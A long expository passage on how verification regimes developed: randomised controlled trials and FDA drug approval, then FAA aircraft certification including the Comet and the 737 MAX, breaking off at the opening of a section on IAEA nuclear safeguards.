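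Doctors had compared groups of patients as early as the eighteenth century, when the naval surgeon James Lind tried six remedies for scurvy on pairs of sailors. The weak point was how doctors assigned patients to groups. By the 1930s careful researchers usually alternated, giving the treatment to every second patient. But a doctor who knows that the next patient will go untreated can hold back a patient he wants to help. *The problematic history of randomised controlled trials* reports that alternation had failed in an MRC trial of a serum for pneumonia, where doctors deliberately put older patients in the control group to avoid wasting serum on them. Older patients are more likely to die of pneumonia, so this would have made the serum look better than it was.

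The statistician Austin Bradford Hill, who had reviewed the serum trial for the MRC, designed the allocation of patients in the streptomycin trial. It had the two steps that *Mechanisms and direction of allocation bias in randomised clinical trials* distinguishes, generating a random sequence and concealing it. Hill used random numbers to draw up a list for each sex at each hospital. He put each assignment, S for streptomycin or C for control, on a card in a sealed, numbered envelope. Staff at a central office opened the next envelope only after a panel had accepted the patient, so nobody could choose patients to suit the treatment.

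The drug shortage made the trial easier to defend. Britain had bought only 50 kilograms of streptomycin, for $320,000, too little for most patients, so a control group deprived nobody of a drug they would otherwise have had. Yoshioka points out that the shortage justifies leaving some patients untreated but does not explain why the MRC chose them at random. He thinks the envelopes gave Hill the comparable groups he wanted and gave the MRC the protection it wanted from people begging for the drug. When a senior physician caught tuberculosis, the MRC found him streptomycin outside the trial so that it would not have to break the system. Junod notes that American researchers, who had plenty of the drug, got less conclusive results.

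Blinding means keeping people from knowing who received which treatment, because hope can influence both how patients feel and how doctors judge them. A trial is double-blind if neither the patients nor the researchers know. The streptomycin trial was not double-blind, because the drug required injections and the researchers did not want to give the controls useless ones. But the three specialists who graded the monthly chest X-rays did not know which patients had taken the drug (Crofton, 2004, *The MRC randomized trial of streptomycin and its legacy*). Crofton, who coordinated the trial at the Brompton Hospital in London, adds that the patients did not know they were in a trial. The consent rules that the United States adopted in 1962 prohibited this.

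Researchers also need to choose a trial's outcome before they see the results. If they examine 20 independent outcomes of a useless drug, and each has a 5 per cent chance of showing a false success, the probability of at least one false success is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. The streptomycin researchers recorded several outcomes, including deaths, X-ray changes, fever, weight and bacteria in the sputum. Death is the easiest to interpret, because a doctor who hopes the drug works can't misjudge whether a patient has died.

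| | Streptomycin and bed rest | Bed rest alone |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 55 | 52 |
| Deaths within six months | 4 (7 per cent) | 14 (27 per cent) |
| Deaths expected if the drug made no difference | 9.25 | 8.75 |

(Crofton gives 15 deaths in the control group, but the statistics that Armitage (2009), in *A statistical note on the analysis of the 1948 MRC streptomycin trial*, calculated from the original report fit 14.)

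The last part of a trial, the significance test, estimates how often chance alone would produce a difference this large. Suppose streptomycin did nothing. The same 18 patients would then have died in either group, and the envelopes would have dealt them out at random. On average 18 × 55/107, or 9.25, would have fallen in the streptomycin group. The actual number was 5.25 lower. The chi-square test squares this gap and divides it by the expected number in each of the four categories (deaths and survivors in both groups):

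χ² = 5.25² × (1/9.25 + 1/8.75 + 1/45.75 + 1/43.25) ≈ 7.4

Armitage calculates a value of 7.38 and thinks Hill almost certainly used this test or an equivalent one. If the drug had no effect, chance would produce a value at least this high in about 0.7 per cent of trials. Researchers conventionally call a result significant if this probability, the P-value, is below 5 per cent. A more cautious version of the test, which Armitage doubts Hill used, gives a P-value of about 1.4 per cent.

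The calculation is valid because the allocation was random. The statistician Ronald Fisher had explained in the 1920s and 1930s that random allocation leaves every unknown difference between patients to chance, and that the effects of chance can be calculated. Hill knew this work but valued random allocation mainly because it stopped doctors from choosing which patients got the drug.

A small P-value does not measure how well a drug works. The death rate was 3.7 times as high without streptomycin, but with so few deaths the true ratio could plausibly have been anywhere from about 1.3 to 10.5. The benefit also faded as patients' bacteria became resistant to the drug. Crofton saw patients improve and then get worse, and by the end of a year 12 of the treated patients and 24 of the controls had died. Giving streptomycin with a second drug largely solved this problem. In a later MRC trial, resistance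 appeared in 70 per cent of patients on streptomycin alone and in at most 9 per cent of those on both drugs (Kerantzas and Jacobs, 2017, *Origins of Combination Therapy for Tuberculosis*).

The control group's results also show how someone like Barlett could collect his letters. After six months, 38 of the 52 patients given only bed rest were alive, and X-rays showed considerable improvement in 8 per cent of the group. Many of these patients would have recommended horsetail weed if they had been taking it.

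Doctors were slow to adopt the method. Junod cites an expert's 1951 estimate that 45 per cent of clinical trials had no control group. Hill himself defended alternation in his textbook until its sixth edition in 1955. Alternation and similar methods remained the most common in trials on pregnancy and newborn babies until the early 1960s.

### Poisoned elixir, thalidomide and two new laws

By the time of the streptomycin trial, the FDA had been reviewing new drugs for ten years. It gained this power because of a disaster in 1937, when the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, the first of the sulfa drugs against bacterial infections. The company dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poisonous chemical related to antifreeze, and did not test the product on animals or people. It killed 107 people, many of them children. The FDA sent out its entire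 field force to recover the bottles, but could do so legally only because the product was mislabeled as an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol when it had none.

The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 required manufacturers to show that a new drug was safe before selling it, but not that it worked. They had to submit "adequate tests by all methods reasonably applicable", but Congress did not specify the tests. If the FDA did not respond within 60 days, which it could extend to 180, the company could sell the drug. FDA officials partly made up for the lack of an effectiveness requirement by treating a worthless drug for cancer or diabetes as unsafe, since a patient who relied on it might go without effective treatment.

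In 1944, the American Medical Association's journal published advice from FDA scientists on designing and analysing drug trials, with a note that it was "an objective, a pattern, and not a regulation". Most companies went on sending the FDA much weaker evidence. William Goodrich, later the FDA's chief counsel, recalled that a company would hand out samples to doctors, and a typical reply was "I tried it out on eight patients and they all got along fine."

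Such a letter is weak evidence that a drug works. In the streptomycin trial, 73 per cent of the controls survived six months without any drug. If eight untreated patients each have that chance of surviving, the chance that all eight survive is 0.73⁸, or about 8 per cent. A company that sent a useless drug to 100 doctors with eight patients each could therefore expect about eight honest letters reporting that every patient had lived. It could send those eight to the FDA and leave out the rest.

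Senator Estes Kefauver began hearings on the drug industry in 1958, at first about its high prices. Companies defended the prices by pointing to the cost of their research, which drew attention to how bad much of the research was. Louis Lasagna, an expert in clinical pharmacology, testified that well-controlled comparisons of drugs were "almost impossible to find". Some of the safety data were also false. The FDA's *Drug Therapeutics & Regulation in the U.S.* describes MER/29, a cholesterol drug that the agency approved in April 1960. The drug caused cataracts and hair loss, and an employee of its maker, Merrell, later gave the agency evidence that the company had falsified laboratory results.

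Kefauver's proposals might still have failed without thalidomide. This sleeping pill, sold widely in Europe, caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies whose mothers took it early in pregnancy. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, had doubts about its safety and never approved it. But Merrell had given samples to thousands of American doctors. Many of their patients did not know the drug was experimental, and more than a dozen affected babies were born in the United States. Kelsey recalled that after years of argument the opposition "suddenly melted away". Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris amendments in October 1962, and other countries tightened their own drug laws.

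The main change in the amendments was a requirement to show that a drug worked, by "substantial evidence" from "adequate and well-controlled" studies. This had little to do with thalidomide, which was a failure of safety. The FDA already had the power to keep an unsafe drug off the market, and Kelsey had used it. The amendments also ended automatic approval after 60 days, made researchers obtain patients' informed consent, and let the FDA set standards for every stage of testing.

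Daniel Benamouzig and Daniel Carpenter, writing for Microsoft's series on testing in other fields, call this arrangement "approval regulation", in which the state requires a minimum set of experiments and can veto the product after seeing some of the results. Companies pay for expensive trials because they can't sell the drug without them.

### What counts as a well-controlled study

Congress did not define "adequate" or "well-controlled". Junod reports that the industry agreed to the phrase late in the negotiations without appreciating what it meant. A government lawyer saw its value immediately and said it "gives us all kinds of power". But for the next few years, companies mostly learned what the FDA wanted from letters rejecting their applications. Some officials feared that helping to design a trial would leave them unable to judge it neutrally.

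The 1962 amendments to US drug law required the FDA to check whether every drug it had approved since 1938 on evidence of safety alone actually worked. In 1966 it hired the National Academy of Sciences to do the review. Thirty expert panels rated each claim made for each drug as "effective", "probably effective", "possibly effective" or "ineffective", with separate categories for qualified approval and for combinations whose ingredients added nothing to each other.

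The FDA could not take a drug off the market on an expert panel's rating alone, because the manufacturer could demand a formal hearing. The agency might have to hold one for every drug it wanted to remove. When it tried to withdraw Panalba, a combination drug made by Upjohn, a court blocked it. Herbert Ley, who ran the FDA's medical bureau and then the whole agency, supported limiting these hearings. In September 1969 the FDA published rules that entitled a company to a hearing only if it could offer the required kind of evidence, including positive results from at least two clinical studies.

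The rules set out what an adequate and well-controlled study had to contain. Researchers could compare the drug with a placebo (a dummy treatment), no treatment, another active drug, or the known course of the disease in earlier patients (historical controls). The FDA would not accept uncontrolled studies as evidence that a drug worked.

The drug manufacturers' association sued in federal court in Delaware. William Beaver, the pharmacologist credited with drafting the definition, told the court in an affidavit that trials separate the few real advances from "a legion of false leads". The court first ruled against the FDA because the agency had not invited public comment before issuing the rules. The FDA reissued them on 8 May 1970, and the same court upheld them later that year in *Pharmaceutical Manufacturers Association v. Richardson*. In 1973 the Supreme Court also approved the approach,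 in *Weinberger v. Hynson, Westcott & Dunning*.

The definition had an immediate effect. By the end of 1971 the FDA had dealt with dozens of requests for hearings and had found no company's evidence good enough to justify one, partly because it had started with the drugs the panels considered worst. The review eventually removed more than 1,000 ineffective drugs and combinations from the market. Robert Temple, who joined the FDA in 1972, described most of the old studies as "inadequate beyond belief". They often had no written protocol, and hardly any had a statistical plan.

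### From legal power to an enforceable standard

| Event | Year | Years until the 1970 definition |
|---|---|---|
| First federal drug law | 1906 | 64 |
| Power to demand evidence of safety | 1938 | 32 |
| Publication of the streptomycin trial | 1948 | 22 |
| Power to demand evidence that a drug works | 1962 | 8 |

Medicines are ancient, so counting from first use would again give a useless number. It took the United States 64 years from the first federal drug law to bring together a method, a written criterion and the power to enforce it. The working system dates from about 1970 because, by then, FDA staff who did not work for the companies were routinely using all three.

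Junod concludes that disasters expanded the FDA's legal authority while the methods for testing safety and effectiveness did not keep pace. This fits 1938 well. Within a year of the elixir deaths, Congress gave the FDA the power to demand adequate tests, ten years before the streptomycin trial showed what an adequate test of a drug's benefits might look like. Her conclusion fits 1962 less well. By then Hill and others had worked out the main features of a good trial, and, as Junod notes, researchers at the National Institutes of Health understood trials better than the FDA did. The FDA still lacked a definition of a good trial that would hold up in court and enough reviewers who knew how to apply it.

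The FDA therefore spent most of the eight years after 1962 writing rules and gaining experience. Much of that experience came from the review of old drugs, for which staff had to read and criticise hundreds of bad studies. In the late 1970s the agency worked with outside advisers and industry on more detailed standards, in the form of nearly 30 guidelines for particular kinds of drug, such as those for ulcers, depression or angina.

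### Objections to the trial as a standard

Trials are poor at finding rare harms. Chloramphenicol, an antibiotic that the FDA approved in 1949, caused a fatal blood disorder in up to about 1 in 20,000 patients. Researchers would have to give the drug to about 60,000 people to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing one case, but the largest trials before approval usually have a few thousand. Trials also end too early to catch harms that take years to appear. Doctors began prescribing diethylstilbestrol, a synthetic hormone, to pregnant women in the 1940s, but researchers in Boston did not confirm until 1971 that it could cause a rare cancer in the women's daughters.

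Critics also object to what trials measure. To save time, many trials use a surrogate outcome, such as lower cholesterol in place of fewer heart attacks. The FDA approved the first statin in 1987 because it lowered cholesterol, and in 1992 it wrote rules for approving some drugs early on surrogates. But MER/29, an earlier drug, was also designed to lower cholesterol, and some patients who took it got cataracts. Trials also report averages, so a drug that helps a third of patients a great deal and harms the rest slightly may look mediocre. Companies usually run the trials of their own drugs and have an interest in choosing a flattering comparison or leaving a bad result unpublished.

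AIDS patients in the 1980s objected that they would die before the trials finished. Some of their organisations asked the FDA to let any patient with a doctor's support join an ongoing trial. The agency refused, arguing that looser trials were less likely to show whether a drug worked, but it created ways for some patients to get experimental drugs outside the trials.

Most of these are good reasons to distrust a particular trial or to keep monitoring a drug after approval, but weaker reasons to rely on another kind of evidence. Doctors' reports and patient records can reveal a rare or delayed harm if it is unusual enough to stand out, as they did for chloramphenicol and diethylstilbestrol. They are much worse at detecting a moderate benefit in a common disease, because the patients who get a drug usually differ in other ways from those who don't. Companies can also distort an uncontrolled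 study more easily than a randomised trial.

The critics are right that a randomised trial is sometimes unnecessary. The MRC did without one for tuberculous meningitis because survival was so rare, and the 1970 rules accepted historical controls in such cases. But companies and patients will be tempted to claim that their disease is equally predictable when it isn't.

### What the FDA changed in 2025 and 2026

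The FDA has recently relaxed the requirement for two trials. A 1997 law already allowed it to accept one adequate and well-controlled study together with confirmatory evidence, such as data on how the drug acts in the body. In September 2025 the agency announced that it would use this option for certain very rare genetic diseases. In February 2026 its commissioner, Marty Makary, and Vinay Prasad, the head of its centre for vaccines and other biological products, wrote that one trial plus confirmatory evidence would become the default for new drugs.

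They had also proposed a "plausible mechanism" pathway in November 2025 for treatments made for one patient or a few, such as a gene-editing therapy for a unique mutation. A randomised trial is impossible with one patient, so the FDA would look for evidence that the treatment had corrected the known cause of the disease and that patients did better than the disease's usual course would predict. Comparing patients with the usual course of the disease is a form of historical control.

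The FDA asked for more evidence in at least one area. In May 2025 Makary and Prasad wrote that they expected new randomised trials before approving Covid-19 vaccines for healthy people under 65. In April, by contrast, the FDA had announced that it would begin to replace animal tests for some antibody drugs with computer models and laboratory-grown human tissue.

One reason to require a second trial is that a useless drug is much less likely to pass two trials by chance than one. At the usual 5 per cent significance threshold, it has about a 1 in 40 chance of appearing beneficial in a single trial, because half of the false positives suggest harm instead. Its chance of appearing beneficial in two independent trials is about 1 in 1,600.

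Requiring a second trial also takes more time and rejects some effective drugs. If each trial has a 90 per cent chance of detecting a real benefit, requiring two successes rejects 19 per cent of effective drugs, compared with 10 per cent for one. A single large trial can give as much protection as two, but only if its result is very strong. The difference in deaths in the streptomycin trial had about a 1 in 300 chance of arising in the drug's favour by luck, so it would not have been strong enough. Streptomycin would have needed the X-rays and the guinea pig results as confirmatory evidence. The safety of a one-trial default depends on how strictly the FDA judges such evidence.

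## Aircraft certification: accepting a design before it carries passengers

A type certificate is an authority's approval of an aircraft's design. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues it in the United States, where an airline may not carry passengers in an airliner whose design lacks one. Drug regulators can ask for a trial because the outcomes they care about are often common enough to measure, as deaths were in the streptomycin trial. Airliners fail catastrophically so rarely that no affordable programme of test flights could measure the rate, so aircraft regulators needed other grounds for believing a design was safe.

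### How a design gets its certificate

The FAA's *How it Works* (2026) describes the process. The manufacturer presents the proposed aircraft and applies for a certificate. The FAA then sets the "certification basis", the rules the design must meet. Existing rules rarely cover everything in a new aircraft, so the FAA writes special conditions for unusual features. It can also accept an alternative to a rule if the manufacturer shows that the alternative is equally safe.

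For each rule, the manufacturer drafts a plan for showing compliance by test, analysis, inspection or simulation. The FAA reviews the plans and settles the acceptance criteria before testing starts, for much the same reason that researchers choose a trial's outcome measures before they see the results.

On the ground, engineers bend the wings of a complete airframe. The structure must carry 1.5 times the limit load, the greatest load expected in service, for three seconds without breaking. Engineers also run an engine at full power and fire dead birds into it from a cannon. *The Aviation Paradox* (Downer, 2017) notes that testers use freshly killed birds because thawed ones have lost moisture, and that specialists still argue about what species to use, how many birds to fire and at what speed.

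FAA inspectors check that the prototype matches the approved drawings, since otherwise the tests would apply to a different aircraft. Test pilots then fly it. If the FAA finds that the design meets every requirement in the certification basis, it issues the type certificate. The manufacturer needs a separate production certificate to build the aircraft in quantity, and each finished aircraft needs an airworthiness certificate showing that it matches the design and is safe to fly.

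The FAA estimates that certifying a new aircraft type takes five to nine years, and certifying an amended version of an existing type takes three to five. After certification, manufacturers must report certain failures in service, and the FAA can order a repair to every aircraft of the type.

The FAA's certification service has just over 1,300 staff, too few to check everything themselves. Federal law lets the agency delegate much of the work to qualified people, many of whom work for the manufacturer. The United States has used some form of delegation since the 1920s.

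### From the first flight to a federal agency

The Wright brothers first flew in December 1903 and had their first accident the same day, according to Higgins's *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation*. The first fatal aeroplane crash was in 1908. For years afterwards, almost anyone in the United States could build an aeroplane and sell rides in it. Manufacturers and airlines asked for federal rules, and Congress passed the Air Commerce Act in May 1926. The Act gave the Department of Commerce the power to certify aircraft, license pilots and investigate accidents.

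Engineers already had a strength test that anyone could repeat. They turned a wing upside down, piled sandbags on it and recorded how much it carried. The department published its standards, and in March 1927 it issued its first type certificate, for the Buhl Airster, a three-seat open biplane. By the end of 1929 it had issued more than 200.

The build time was therefore 24 years, counting from the first flight. By then, the department's inspectors, who did not work for the manufacturers, were using the measure, the standards and the legal power together. However, the department was also supposed to promote aviation, a duty that the FAA inherited and kept until 1996. If the regulator must have no promotional role, the build time becomes 93 years.

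The early rules also covered much less than the modern ones:

| Step | Year | Years after the first flight |
|---|---|---|
| First death in an aeroplane crash | 1908 | 5 |
| First US type certificate | 1927 | 24 |
| International convention on civil aviation | 1944 | 41 |
| Single US agency for air safety | 1958 | 55 |
| Damage-tolerance rule for structures | 1978 | 75 |
| Numerical target for system failures in FAA guidance | 1982 | 79 |

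The 1944 convention, which 52 countries signed in Chicago, obliged each country to recognise the others' airworthiness certificates if they met common minimum standards. In June 1956, two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people on board. Neither design was at fault. No controller was keeping aircraft apart in that airspace, so the pilots had to spot each other by eye. After the collision, Congress created the Federal Aviation Agency in 1958, later renamed the Federal Aviation Administration, and gave it control of both air traffic and safety rules.

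### The Comet and metal fatigue

In 1952 the Comet, built by the British firm de Havilland, became the first jet airliner to carry paying passengers. In January 1954 one broke up in the air near the island of Elba. The airline stopped flying Comets, modified everything it thought might have caused the crash, and resumed flights in March. Two weeks later another broke up near Naples. The two crashes killed 56 people.

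Government engineers at Farnborough put a whole Comet fuselage in a tank and simulated the pressure changes of each flight by pumping water into the cabin and letting it out. After the equivalent of about 3,000 flights, the cabin tore open from the corner of a window. The cause was metal fatigue, in which repeated loads lengthen a tiny crack, even though each load is far too small to break the part by itself. Stress concentrates at sharp corners, and the Comet's windows were nearly square.

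De Havilland had tested the Comet for fatigue, and its test section had survived some 18,000 cycles. But engineers had earlier pressurised that section to about twice the normal level to prove its strength. This permanently stretched the metal at the corners and left it compressed once the pressure was released, which slows the growth of cracks. The test section was therefore more resistant to fatigue than the aircraft that carried passengers. An improved Comet returned in 1958, but by then Britain had lost its lead in commercial jets, according to Harvard Magazine's *When Systems Fracture*.

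US rules had let designers deal with fatigue by estimating how long a part would last and having it replaced before then. From 1956 designers could instead make a structure "fail-safe", so that if one part broke, the parts around it would carry the load. But nobody had to show how long those parts would last, or that an inspector would find the broken one before they failed too. In May 1977 the tailplane of a Boeing 707 freighter came off near Lusaka, killing the six people on board. The tailplane had a fail-safe design, but a fatigue crack had broken one part, and the backup gave way before anyone noticed the break.

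The FAA's damage-tolerance rule of 1978 requires designers to assume that cracks exist, calculate how fast they grow, and schedule inspections to find them in time. Suppose a crack takes 12,000 flights to grow from the smallest size an inspector can detect to the size at which the part breaks. Inspections every 4,000 flights give three chances to find it. If each inspection misses 10 per cent of cracks, all three will miss about one in a thousand. This assumes that the misses are independent, but the same inspector may miss a crack in an awkward corner every time.

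Damage tolerance analysis also had a weakness, because it concentrated on single cracks. In 1988, small cracks at many neighbouring rivet holes joined up on an old Aloha Airlines Boeing 737, and part of the roof tore off in flight, killing a flight attendant. *Anatomy of a disaster* (Downer, 2010) calls this an "epistemic accident", meaning one that results from a mistaken belief about how the technology behaves rather than from negligence. Ten years after the accident, the FAA began to require evidence from fatigue tests of full-size structures that such widespread cracking would not appear within an aircraft's planned life.

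Each of these rules came from an investigation that established why an aircraft had failed. Under international rules, investigators aim to prevent future accidents and do not assign blame, which makes witnesses more willing to talk. Since 1997, US airlines, unions and government agencies have also worked together in the Commercial Aviation Safety Team to look for hazards before they cause a crash. Analysts check recordings from ordinary flights for warning signs such as overly fast approaches, and staff can report mistakes anonymously without punishment. Higgins puts the risk of dying as a passenger on a US airline at less than 1 in 98 million.

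### One catastrophic failure in a billion hours

Engineers can test a wing by loading it until it breaks, but an airliner also depends on hydraulics, electrics, instruments and flight controls, which can fail in thousands of combinations. For these systems, the regulators' target is that a catastrophic failure condition should occur less than once in a billion flight hours. A failure condition is a dangerous state of the aircraft, such as the loss of all hydraulic power, whatever causes it.

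FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) traces the number to British regulators in the 1960s, who needed a standard for the supersonic airliner Concorde. They reasoned as follows:

- Severe accidents of all kinds happened about once in a million flight hours, or 10⁻⁶ per hour.
- Systems caused roughly 10 per cent of them, so the allowance for systems was 10⁻⁷ per hour.
- An aircraft had perhaps 100 catastrophic failure conditions, so each could have one hundredth of the allowance, or 10⁻⁹ per hour.

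Only the accident rate in this calculation resembles a measurement. The 10 per cent was a rough estimate, and the regulators assumed 100 failure conditions because adding up the real ones was impractical. An aircraft with 300 such conditions, each just within the limit, would have three times the intended risk. The FAA adopted the approach in 1982 and has not changed the numbers since. For less severe failures, guidance allows a probability of 10⁻⁷ per hour if they are "hazardous" and 10⁻⁵ if they are "major".

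A low calculated probability of failure is not enough to certify a design. The FAA warns in its guidance that even 10⁻⁹ is insufficient if experience shows that the failure can happen. The FAA also set out a fail-safe principle in its 1988 guidance, which told designers to assume that any single component will fail during a flight, however unlikely that is, and to make sure the aircraft can still land safely.

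A test lasting a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, would be too short to show that a failure rate is below the target of 10⁻⁹ per hour. If the true rate is 10⁻⁹, the chance of no failure in T hours is e^(−T/10⁹), which is 37 per cent after a billion hours. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below the target, engineers would need about three billion hours without a failure, which would take a thousand aircraft flying day and night 342 years.

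Software would still need impractically long testing if developers fixed bugs as they found them and projected the improvement forwards. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, applied this method to data from six programs, with a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. Finding the last bug that had to be fixed to meet the target would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years of testing, depending on the program.

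### Redundancy and its hidden assumption

Engineers get around the limits of testing mainly with redundancy. They can show by testing that a component fails less than once in 10,000 flights. If an aircraft has two of them and can fly with either, the probability that both fail on the same flight is less than 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴, or one in 100 million. Analysts trace the effects of each part's failure, and also trace each catastrophe back to the combinations of failures that could cause it.

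Multiplying the two probabilities is valid only if the failures are independent. Suppose that 1 per cent of the component's failures have a cause that also disables its twin. The probability of losing both is then at least 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻², or one in a million, which is a hundred times higher than the figure that assumes independence. Downer (2009), in *When Failure is an Option*, argues that ambiguities about independence make regulators' predictions from redundancy imperfect. A flock of birds, for example, can hit several engines at once. In June 1982 a British Airways 747 flew through volcanic ash near Java and lost all four engines, though the crew restarted enough of them to land.

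The FAA therefore expects manufacturers to search for shared causes of failure. Engineers examine each zone of the aircraft for equipment that could damage other equipment nearby, study outside events such as lightning and burst tyres, and look for errors in design or maintenance that would affect every copy of a part. These studies catch many problems, but they miss any that nobody has thought of.

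### Downer's explanation of why it works

Airlines have flown most types of airliner long enough to show that regulators' predictions were about right, although by this reasoning they should often have been badly wrong. Downer argues in *The Aviation Paradox* that the predictions really come from the known accident records of earlier airliners, which new ones closely resemble, rather than from the tests and models. The FAA satisfies itself that the changes will do no harm and expects similar reliability. Manufacturers correct details after each accident but otherwise keep their designs stable for the same reason. They adopted electronic flight controls and composite materials, for example, only after air forces had used both for decades.

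If Downer is right, the skill does not transfer to an unfamiliar machine. He contrasts airliners with nuclear reactors, which are too few and too varied to have built up such a record. His example within aviation is Concorde, for which regulators devised the billion-hour calculation. Concorde differed from other airliners in its wings, materials and cruising altitude. It had one fatal crash in about 50,000 flights, and Downer concludes that it was at least ten times less reliable than ordinary jets.

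One crash is weak evidence for that, because an aircraft with a true rate of one fatal crash per million flights would have about a 5 per cent chance of crashing at least once in 50,000 flights. The Boeing 787 is a better example. Its lithium-ion batteries were new to large airliners, and Boeing had calculated that one would give off smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours. In January 2013 two batteries failed within the fleet's first 100,000 hours, and the FAA grounded the fleet.

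Historians of engineering have objected that such doubts about tests rarely matter in practice. Downer cites Edward Constant's remark that "most of our stuff works most of the time," and replies that "most of the time" is not enough when the claim is one failure in a billion hours. He deals less convincingly with Slayton and Spinardi, who found that many engineers considered the 787's composite structure a radical innovation. Downer takes this as proof of how conservative the industry is, but his theory becomes hard to test if any successful innovation can count as a small one.

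Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, give an explanation that leaves more room for analysis. The aviation industry's software standard sets 71 objectives for the most critical programs and 26 for those whose failure would be minor. Rushby and his co-authors suggest that meeting more objectives makes certifiers more confident that a program has no dangerous fault at all. If p is the probability that it has none, and f is the chance that a faulty program fails on any one flight, the probability of n flights without a failure is:

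P(n) = p + (1 − p)(1 − f)ⁿ

This never falls below p, however large n becomes. If p is 0.99, even a fleet that makes a hundred million flights has at least a 99 per cent chance of never having such a failure. To guard against the remaining 1 per cent, certifiers need to trust the software only for the first few months, when few aircraft are flying. Each trouble-free period then justifies confidence in the next, when the fleet is larger.

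This explains how regulators can accept new software before it has a service record. Estimating p is difficult. Rushby and colleagues propose asking certifiers for their judgement or counting how many similar systems have never failed in use. The second method relies on past experience, just as Downer says regulators do. The scheme also makes the first passengers part of the test, so somebody has to act quickly when an early failure occurs.

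### The 737 MAX

Boeing applied in January 2012 to certify the 737 MAX, a new version of an airliner that had been flying since the 1960s. The FAA approved it in March 2017 by amending the existing certificate. The MAX had larger engines, mounted further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose back down by moving the tail. The software relied on one sensor at a time, a vane that measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

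If that sensor failed, MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly when nothing was wrong. Boeing rated such a failure in normal flight as "major", two grades below catastrophic, because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and counteract it within about four seconds. A catastrophic rating would have ruled out dependence on a single sensor. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond and had judged the result catastrophic.

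Boeing also left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. In October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered it on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, amid several alarms, and the crew lost control. In December FAA analysts estimated that the flaw, if uncorrected, would cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency had reminded pilots of the emergency procedure and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing changed the software. An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in the same way in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people, and regulators then grounded the MAX worldwide for 20 months.

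According to the Congressional Research Service (2020), a House of Representatives committee blamed Boeing's assumptions, a "culture of concealment" at the company, and weak oversight by the FAA, which had delegated much of the work to Boeing. Boeing later admitted to giving misleading information about when MCAS could operate to the FAA group that sets pilots' training. The FAA disputes that Boeing certified itself and points out that FAA pilots tested MCAS in flight. But an agency that relies on a manufacturer's employees needs enough specialists of its own to notice what those employees leave out. The Congressional Research Service's *Delegation of Federal Aviation Administration Certification Authorities to Aviation Manufacturers* cites a 2015 government audit that found the FAA had no comprehensive way to work out how many certification staff it needed.

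The MAX also complicates Downer's argument. Nearly all of the aircraft's design had been in service for decades, but the fatal part was a small addition with no service record. A stable design is reassuring only if someone correctly identifies what has changed. Boeing had a commercial reason to play down the differences, because airlines did not want to send their 737 pilots back to the simulator.

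### Reforms and their state in 2026

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It tightened oversight of delegated work and required manufacturers to tell the FAA about safety-critical features such as MCAS. The FAA's 2024 guidance on system failures accordingly puts more emphasis on documenting how quickly pilots must respond. Since 2022 companies have had to investigate any claim that managers interfered with employees doing FAA work, and report the result to the agency.

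The FAA began writing a rule in 2014 to make manufacturers adopt safety management systems, which are formal procedures for finding and controlling hazards, but did not complete it until 2024. Airlines already had to have these systems while the rule for manufacturers was being written, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Boeing 737 Max to Fly Again, Clouded by Certification Concerns*.

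In January 2024, a panel covering an unused door opening blew off an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight. The bolts that should have held it were missing. Nobody died, but Downer, in *What Boeing’s Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, finds it ominous that such a simple and preventable error endangered an airliner. A type certificate covers the design, so it gives little protection if the factory does not follow that design. The FAA capped MAX production at 38 a month and had raised the limit to 47 by the summer of 2026.

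In July 2026 the FAA announced that Boeing could again issue airworthiness certificates for all its new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft (Funk, 2026, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*). The agency had taken over this work for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. From September 2025 Boeing and FAA inspectors did the final checks in alternate weeks, and the FAA restored Boeing's authority after their findings proved similar. This was a sensible comparison, though Boeing's inspectors knew that the FAA was watching. It also provides little evidence about design approval, where the MAX went wrong.

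The FAA wants design approval to go faster too. Flying's *FAA Plans to Streamline Aircraft Certification Process* describes a plan to modernise the standards so that fewer projects need exemptions and special conditions. Updated rules would save work on features that are now familiar, but a special condition may be the only rule written for a new one. Electric air taxis will have many new features. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the European regulator plans to hold air taxis that carry passengers over cities to the same 10⁻⁹ target. It would do so before they have any service record to support the calculation.

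The last two versions of the MAX took much longer to certify than the usual three to five years. On 3 August 2026 the FAA approved the smallest, the MAX 7, after almost a decade of review. The FAA (2026) required changes to its flight-control software, its crew alerts and an engine anti-ice system that could overheat and weaken the surrounding structure. It certified the largest, the MAX 10, on 20 October. Vasile (2026), in *FAA Certifies 737 MAX 10*, expects deliveries to begin in 2027. *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the approval also triggered new safety requirements for MAX aircraft already in service. A December 2022 law gives their owners three years to add a further check on the angle sensors and a way for pilots to silence false stall warnings.

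## Nuclear safeguards: inspecting a state that may cheat

Nuclear safeguards are the checks with which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body, tries to detect whether a government is using its civilian nuclear programme to build weapons. A government that is secretly building a bomb wants the inspection to fail, whereas Boeing, even though it misled the FAA about MCAS, shared the regulator's interest in preventing crashes. The government also controls the plants, keeps the records and decides whether inspectors may enter the country.

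### One bomb's worth of material

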